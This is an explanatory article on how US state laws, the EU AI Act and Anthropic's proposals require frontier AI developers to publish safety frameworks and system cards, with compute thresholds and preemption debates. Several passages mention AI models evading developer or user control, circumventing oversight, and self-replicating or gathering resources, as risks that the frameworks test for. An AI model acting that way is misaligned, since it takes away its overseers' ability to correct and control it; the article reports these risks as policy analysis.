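# Secure Development Frameworks and System Cards as Transparency Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

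## The two documents and the proposal to require them

A secure development framework sets out how an AI company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A system card, published with a particular model, summarises how the company tested the model, what the tests found and which safeguards the company applied. Companies began voluntarily publishing system cards in 2022 and frameworks in 2023. In July 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* that the law require both documents from the largest developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since adopted versions of that requirement. The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a separate document about writing software with fewer security flaws.

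### What developers know and outsiders don't

Both documents concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy texts), which sixteen companies signed up to, define them as general-purpose models that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best existing ones. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

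Developers train a frontier model on a huge body of text to predict the next word, then train it further on human preferences. They do not choose its abilities one by one, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Anthropic, in a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously sprout a rocket boost. Each new model therefore needs to be checked, and its developer has access to it first.

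That head start can last months. According to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the public release. In between, it gave more than 50 outside experts access to an early version with minimal safety measures so they could probe it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI often described the risks by reference to that version because it showed what GPT-4 would do without most of the safeguards. The public got the later, safer version, so readers could not check OpenAI's account of the early one. OpenAI also warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the card.

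Outsiders lack more than test results. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts that a government would want while a model is still in training: where the computing clusters are and who owns them, what security the developer has in place, which internal teams and outside bodies will run the tests, and how many weeks they will have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers also disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models they use in-house. Independent researchers often test public models after release, but they can't test models that are only used in-house.

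### How a test leads to a decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, or protecting its "weights", the numbers that make up the model. In a framework, the developer promises, before it knows the test results, that if an evaluation shows a model has crossed a given threshold, it will put specified safeguards in place before going further.

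The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows the mechanism in detail. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that the US government applies to laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it met either of two conditions:

- access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow;
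- it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which the policy defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks.

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted both the abilities a model already had and those it could gain from further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. Including the abilities it could gain matters because a model can do badly on a test when the testers don't try hard enough to bring out its full ability, a process specialists call elicitation.

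If a model reached level 3, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. Before deployment, it would also need strong controls on misuse, and the model would have to pass intensive "red-teaming", in which experts play the part of an attacker. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these standards.

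An outsider could hold the company to one of the two conditions for level 3 more easily than to the other. Anyone with the task results can check whether a model scored above 50%, but whether a model "substantially" raises the risk of a biological attack is a judgement the company makes under the policy.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an association of leading developers, gives two reasons for using capability as the trigger: it tracks potential hazards more directly than the amount of computation spent on training, and developers can currently measure it more easily than they can quantify risk. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold alone may not account for how people will use the system after release. For example, a model that can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure poses a different risk as a free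 download than it does behind a monitored service.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

The system card descends from the model card, a much more modest document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. It suggested nine sections, running from basic details and intended use through metrics, data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. The proposal arose from a concern about fairness. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper therefore asked developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups. Its two worked examples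 were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

The model card proposal did not discuss catastrophe, but two of its features have lasted. It included policymakers among its intended readers because they need to understand how a system may fail. It also allowed companies to withhold proprietary training techniques, so the question of what a developer may keep private has existed since the format began. Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them.

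In February 2022 Meta pointed out that a card for a single model gives little information about the product that uses it. A product usually combines several models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed "System Cards" that would describe the components and how they interact. The first, announced in Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed.

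OpenAI adopted Meta's term "system card" but shifted the focus to dangers. It published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 and later one for GPT-4, where it credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. Like Meta's version, the GPT-4 card covers more than the model, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring. The risks OpenAI tested for include weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Developers used different names for these documents for a while. Anthropic called its equivalent document for Claude 2 a model card, and in its 2023 policy it promised more of them for significant new models.

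Frameworks originated separately, with the Alignment Research Center's suggestion that companies adopt responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and says it was the first major AI company to do so. The British government also asked companies that year to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* refers to that request.

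The Seoul commitments made this a common pledge. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it would stay below them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Signatories from outside the United States and Europe included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's press release.

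Only some of the companies complied. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published policy in March 2025. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, so at least eight of the twenty had missed the deadline. They faced no penalty because nobody had the power to impose one. That same month, Anthropic wrote in a response to a draft report from California's working group on frontier models that the law required no company to have a safety policy, to publish one or to document its tests, "and therefore not all companies do".

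### The proposal of 7 July 2025

Anthropic proposed the requirement as an interim step while industry, governments and academics worked out agreed safety standards, which it thought could take "months to years". It intended the text to suit federal, state or international law and organised the requirement into six tenets.

The first limits the duty to the largest developers. Anthropic suggested identifying them by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue and research spending. Its examples of possible thresholds were annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It said it had discussed these figures internally, and it asked start-ups for their views.

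Each covered developer would need a secure development framework that describes how it will assess and mitigate unreasonable risks. Those risks would have to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from "misaligned model autonomy", meaning a model that acts on its own against its developer's intentions. Cyberattacks are not on this minimum list.

Publication is a separate tenet. The developer would post the framework on its public website, with reasonable redactions for sensitive material, and formally self-certify that it is complying with it. When it deploys a model, it would also publish a system card summarising the testing procedures, results and mitigations, and it would update the card after any substantial revision of the model.

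The fifth tenet makes it unlawful for a developer to lie about its compliance. Anthropic presented this as a whistleblower protection. Whistleblower laws typically protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, so an employee who reveals that the company ignored a voluntary policy may not be protected. If false claims of compliance are illegal, existing laws can protect employees who report them. Anthropic added that the ban would focus enforcement on purposeful misconduct.

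Finally, the standards should start flexible and lightweight, and change as consensus on good practice develops. Anthropic argued that rigid government rules would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

A longer text accompanied the announcement. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that this text would require each framework to name a responsible corporate officer and describe how employees can raise concerns, and that developers would have to keep their frameworks for at least five years. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would first have 30 days to fix the violation.

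### Three reasons, and how well they hold

Anthropic's first reason was that a legal requirement would standardise what the better companies already did. It modelled its proposed framework on its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. California's legislature soon reached a similar view of the voluntary system. In SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of safety rules). Anthropic was proposing to make its rivals do what it already did, which would place little extra burden on Anthropic itself. That is a reason to read the details with care, but it isn't an argument against the requirement, which would bind Anthropic too. A more serious difficulty is that standardisation is in tension with the sixth tenet, because the more freedom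 each developer has over the form and content of its documents, the less a reader can compare them.

The second reason for requiring the documents was that companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as models grew more powerful, when the disclosures would matter most. Anthropic later praised SB 53 on the ground that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A duty to publish a framework keeps some framework in public view, but companies can still openly change its contents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary.

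Third, Anthropic argued that frameworks and system cards could provide evidence to help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted, since people disagree about whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks. This is the most ambitious of the three claims because it requires the documents to be accurate and informative as well as public. It also suited the politics of the time. Axios, reporting on the proposal the same day, called transparency a light-touch approach and described the Trump administration as uninterested in strict rules. Legislators could vote to gather more information whether or not they believed the risks were serious.

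### Duties to disclose and duties to act

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report something. A substantive duty is a legal duty to act, such as meeting a safety standard or withholding a dangerous model. The voluntary commitments included both kinds of promise. In Seoul, companies promised to be open about their methods and, in extreme cases, not to deploy. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised both model cards and a pause. The 2025 proposal would have made only the disclosure promises legally binding.

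Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, reports this accurately in the system card, and releases the model anyway with no added safeguards. The six tenets do not forbid the release itself. A regulator or court could stop it under a substantive duty, and Anthropic (2026) later proposed government powers of that kind in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

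With self-certification, a developer whose own framework had ruled out such a release could no longer truthfully certify that it was complying, and a false certificate would break the law. The developer would have to add the safeguards, hold the model back or rewrite the framework in public. A disclosure law can thus indirectly give legal weight to a promise about conduct, but only one the developer chose to make. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep the framework vague, so that the company has little to certify.

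## Which developers and models the laws cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), was the first of three American state laws to require the two documents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeat its definitions almost word for word. In the EU, the AI Act contains the legal duties, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet them.

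| Law or proposal | Training computation | Revenue or spending | Dates | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
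| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties | Signed July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency handles filings |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | None | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
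| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | A possible criterion, with no figure | About $100 million revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending | Not law | |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Also $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research and development | Not law | |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The state laws also count operations on whole numbers.

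The state laws set two tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only these companies must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under both laws but face little risk of a penalty for breaching them.

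Revenue here means the gross revenue of the whole corporate group. A retailer or advertising company that trains one sufficiently large model enters the upper tier at once, even if it earns nothing from AI. A start-up that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, however, does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Many summaries of these laws give the wrong dates or thresholds, especially for New York. The bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and her signing memorandum objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*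 (2026). The March amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the law takes effect in January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* instead gives July 2027 and lists audit duties that the amended law does not contain.

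The Illinois Act sets a 2028 start date only for the framework and the audits, so its other duties, including transparency reports and incident reports, begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027. A summary in the National Law Review instead gives 2028 for both kinds of report. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, since California has required the same companies to have a framework since January 2026.

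### Counting the computation

Developers can estimate the computation used in training with a simple rule:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

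Consider a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nine times the EU threshold but 10% below the states' threshold. The developer might then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. If this and other later training use another 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the states' threshold.

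All three state laws count the computing operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Without that rule, a developer could avoid the law by stopping the original run just short of 10²⁶ operations and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

The rule doesn't fully settle which computation counts toward the threshold. Developers often use one model to write training text for another, and the state laws don't specify whether the computation used to write that text counts. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes such "synthetic data generation" in the total. The state definitions also don't address abandoned runs or small experiments. These gaps don't matter for a model at ten times the threshold, but they could determine whether the laws cover the model in the example.

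Outsiders need the number of parameters and training tokens to check a developer's calculation of training compute, but companies often keep these figures secret. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it. The public will then know which companies accept that they are in the upper tier, but not which others should have registered.

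### Cheaper training and distilled models

Training gets cheaper in two ways, which have opposite effects on the law's coverage. When chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers more developers than its drafters intended. The revenue test limits this effect by sparing small companies the heaviest duties. When training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so the law covers fewer models. For example, if a better method halves the computation needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations takes 8 × 10²⁵ and does not count as a frontier model under state law, even though its abilities are the same.

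This second problem is more serious, and the revenue test does not address it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 nevertheless performed close to the leading closed models of the time.

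Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original bill addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, but the amended law dropped that clause. A student is more naturally described as a new model than as a modified teacher, so the phrase "other material modifications" may not cover it. If courts agree, even a large frontier developer could release a capable student without the risk summaries it must publish for the teacher.

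A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and fine-tunes it using little computing power probably does not become a frontier developer, even though the combined total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. This is because the California and New York laws refer to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". That result seems right for a start-up adapting a model to medical records, but less so if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

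### Low revenue and foreign developers

A company can be very capable and earn almost nothing. When Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, its founders planned to sell no product until they had built a superintelligent system, and investors gave them $1 billion within months. If a company with that plan trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, its low revenue would exempt it from every state's requirement to publish a framework.

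Both of Anthropic's proposals would close this gap, because a company could qualify through its spending instead of its revenue. The June 2026 version raised the revenue threshold to the states' $500 million, counted only AI revenue, and set a numerical computation threshold for the first time, using the EU's 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore have covered the model in the worked example before any later training, provided the developer met the revenue or spending threshold. Either version would cover Anthropic, and a spending test would also cover well-funded rivals with little revenue. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the change, but spending on research is still better evidence than sales that a company can afford to test its models.

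California's legislature accepted the risk for now. It wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The laws' definitions make no exception for foreign developers who publish their model weights, but the laws are harder to enforce against them. Putting weights online for others to copy counts as deployment in all three states, and New York's law reaches any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. The EU's rules likewise apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, and their partial exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most dangerous class. A state attorney general has little leverage to collect a penalty from a company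 with no staff or assets in the United States. An American firm that hosts the downloaded model is generally not its developer, so it doesn't take on the duty to publish a framework.

### Could the law use capability instead?

Legislators use thresholds based on computation as a stand-in for dangerous ability, although companies already use thresholds based on ability itself in their frameworks.

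Developers learn a model's abilities only by testing it, so a law that covered only models with dangerous abilities would impose the duty to test after the testing was done. A developer could also avoid the law by testing badly. California's instructions to its Department of Technology favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, which a pure capability test would not allow.

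The EU combines the two approaches. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, using criteria that include benchmark results, the number of users and the model's size, so it could in principle cover a distilled model or an efficient one like V3. This seems better than a single threshold, because using less compute does not by itself exempt a model. However, it gives developers less certainty and requires a regulator with enough expertise to identify the models worth designating. The American states have no equivalent power to designate models.

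### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state AI laws by passing a statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. An attempt to preempt them through the fiscal 2026 defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

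President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objects that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to do this. None of these measures is a statute, and the frontier laws remain on the books.

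Political pressure has worked better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate majority leader, and it later died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

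In March the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considered too burdensome (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June. It would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies build AI models and required frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

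They later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws already passed.

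Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. At a debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that states might define AI products differently. That worry is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for the frontier laws, because their definitions are nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*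 (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Some differences remain. For example, Illinois requires audits, and California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, while the other two states give them 72 hours.

Once Illinois's emergency management agency designates a federal law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, a developer that complies with that law counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act. California and New York have a similar arrangement for incident reports only. Congress could therefore remove some of the overlap between federal and state requirements without preempting the state laws.

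Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The objection is especially strong for the thresholds, because better training methods let capable models fall below a fixed number of operations, and a freeze could stop states from lowering that number. Trahan's approach would let states tighten their laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are tighter. A state law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and no audits would cover more developers than the FRONTIER Act but require less of each. By 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text that might settle such a case.

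## What a framework must cover

SB 53's main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten listed subjects.

Most of the ten items a framework must cover concern catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evades the control of its developer or user.

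A developer can deal with each subject in one line or in several pages. The table gives invented examples of both.

| SB 53 heading | Minimal answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | Lists some standards | Says which parts the company follows, which it doesn't, and why |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Refers to "severe" capabilities | Says who could do what with the model, compared with which existing tools, and what test result would count |
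| 3. Safeguards | Promises "appropriate" measures | Matches specific measures to each threshold and explains how the company checks that they work |
| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Says that management reviews the results | Says who decides, what they read, and what would stop a release |
| 5. Outside assessors | Says that the company may consult experts | Says when outsiders must test a model, what access they get, and what they can publish |
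| 6. Updating | Promises an annual review | Lists events that trigger a review and says how much change makes a model "substantially modified" |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Mentions encryption and access controls | Says which attackers the defences should stop |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Says that a response plan exists | Gives triggers and deadlines, and says who can shut a model down |
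| 9. Internal governance | Refers to clear responsibilities | Identifies the responsible officer and explains how staff can report breaches |
| 10. Risk from internal use | Says that company policy applies in-house | Says which internal uses count and how the company watches for a model that evades oversight |

The section sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer could try to comply by giving answers like those in the middle column. A court might rule that an answer with too little content doesn't "describe" anything, but the statute provides little basis for deciding how much is enough.

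### How OpenAI and Anthropic answer

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety practice. Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The Anthropic examples below come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so they show how specific a company is willing to be, but not necessarily what California can enforce.

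OpenAI says that its approach draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it doesn't say which parts it follows. It also promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't define an acceptable level or match particular safeguards to its capability tiers.

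OpenAI says more about the review before deployment. It commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might mean that reasoning no longer holds. Anyone who could read those conditions could later check whether they had occurred.

SB 53 also covers the review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but the section doesn't define that word. Anthropic gives its own partial definition by requiring its periodic risk reports to cover, at a minimum, any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

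OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside assessors but does not commit to doing so. Anthropic promises an external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. However, a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's very high threshold for automating research. Below that threshold, Anthropic promises a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, requests one.

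OpenAI lists these security measures for model weights: encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, logging and physical inspections. The list doesn't show whether they would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. RAND, a research institute, ranks security by the attackers it should withstand, and Google DeepMind uses that scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* now sets the company's target against misuse risks at "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

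OpenAI's section on incidents describes the stages of the company's response, from detection to finding the root cause. It sets no deadlines of its own and doesn't specify how serious an incident must be to warrant shutting down a model.

On governance, OpenAI makes one legal entity responsible for compliance in the United States and another for compliance in the EU, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it makes deployment decisions. Anthropic gives that responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Its staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who receives the reports does not answer to that officer. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version were misleading.

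OpenAI's approach to internal use looks narrower than that of California's SB 53. The law covers any catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", and only for circumvention. If an employee used an unreleased model to help design a weapon, that risk would fall under SB 53 but apparently not under OpenAI's process, although the company's security controls for insiders might catch the misuse.

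### Anthropic's proposals and the EU Code

Anthropic's July 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* lists fewer requirements for a framework than SB 53 does. Besides the officer, whistleblower and record-keeping duties, it would require a developer to identify the models covered, describe its assessments and safeguards, and explain how it revises its framework. Before deploying a model, the developer would also have to confirm that it had implemented the framework.

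Anthropic's text requires a named officer, a description of the whistleblower process and a confirmation before each deployment, none of which SB 53's ten headings specifically require. SB 53 otherwise covers more, with separate requirements on outside assessors, the security of model weights, incidents and internal use that Anthropic's text lacks. The omission of internal use matters most, because a company may use its most capable model in-house for months before it releases anything.

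By June 2026 Anthropic wanted frameworks to cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It had added cyber operations but dropped chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers would also describe their security programme in general terms in the framework and, under a separate duty, engage an independent evaluator.

The EU Code goes further than SB 53 on how to test. In METR's (2025) example framework, which is based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, the developer sets points during development and deployment at which it runs a light or full evaluation. It must use state-of-the-art elicitation, leave safety margins, and run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour. Its tests must also be reproducible and have both internal validity (the result reflects what the test is meant to measure) and external validity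 (the result holds outside the test). The example also includes estimates of when future models might reach higher risk tiers.

California doesn't explicitly require any of this. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations, which California's definition doesn't include as a route to harm. OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it prepared under the Code, so the full version may give more detail on testing.

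### One biological threshold, step by step

The first threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, shows how the parts of a framework fit together. It concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. This one describes people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. An AI model might supply the skills they lack.

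A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" such people obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic sets a separate, higher threshold for new kinds of weapon, which involves a team with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model would reach this higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

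A framework should then specify the test for whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the policy doesn't. Anthropic says that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show this, and promises instead to publish its evaluations and results in risk reports. A precise list of dangerous skills could help an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish everything. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that concerned it and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. It also notes that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

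To test for a dangerous ability, OpenAI sets cutoff scores in advance on proxy tests, which measure something related because testers can't safely measure the ability itself. Suppose the proxy is a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures and the cutoff is 60%. A model that scores 25% after testers have tried hard to draw out its best performance probably isn't close to the threshold. A model that scores 80% might be, but answering questions is easier than making a weapon, so OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. If OpenAI can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it may treat the model as though it had. OpenAI doesn't publish the cutoff scores in its framework.

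For safeguards, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections, which it developed under the old system of AI Safety Levels. They include:

- filters on the model's inputs and outputs at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, a system it trained to block dangerous requests and answers;
- exemptions from the filters for trusted users, such as legitimate biologists;
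- red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and monitoring of new attacks;
- controls against theft of the weights.

Anthropic also recommends that every AI developer make a strong argument that using its products or stealing its model weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

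Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision afterwards. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

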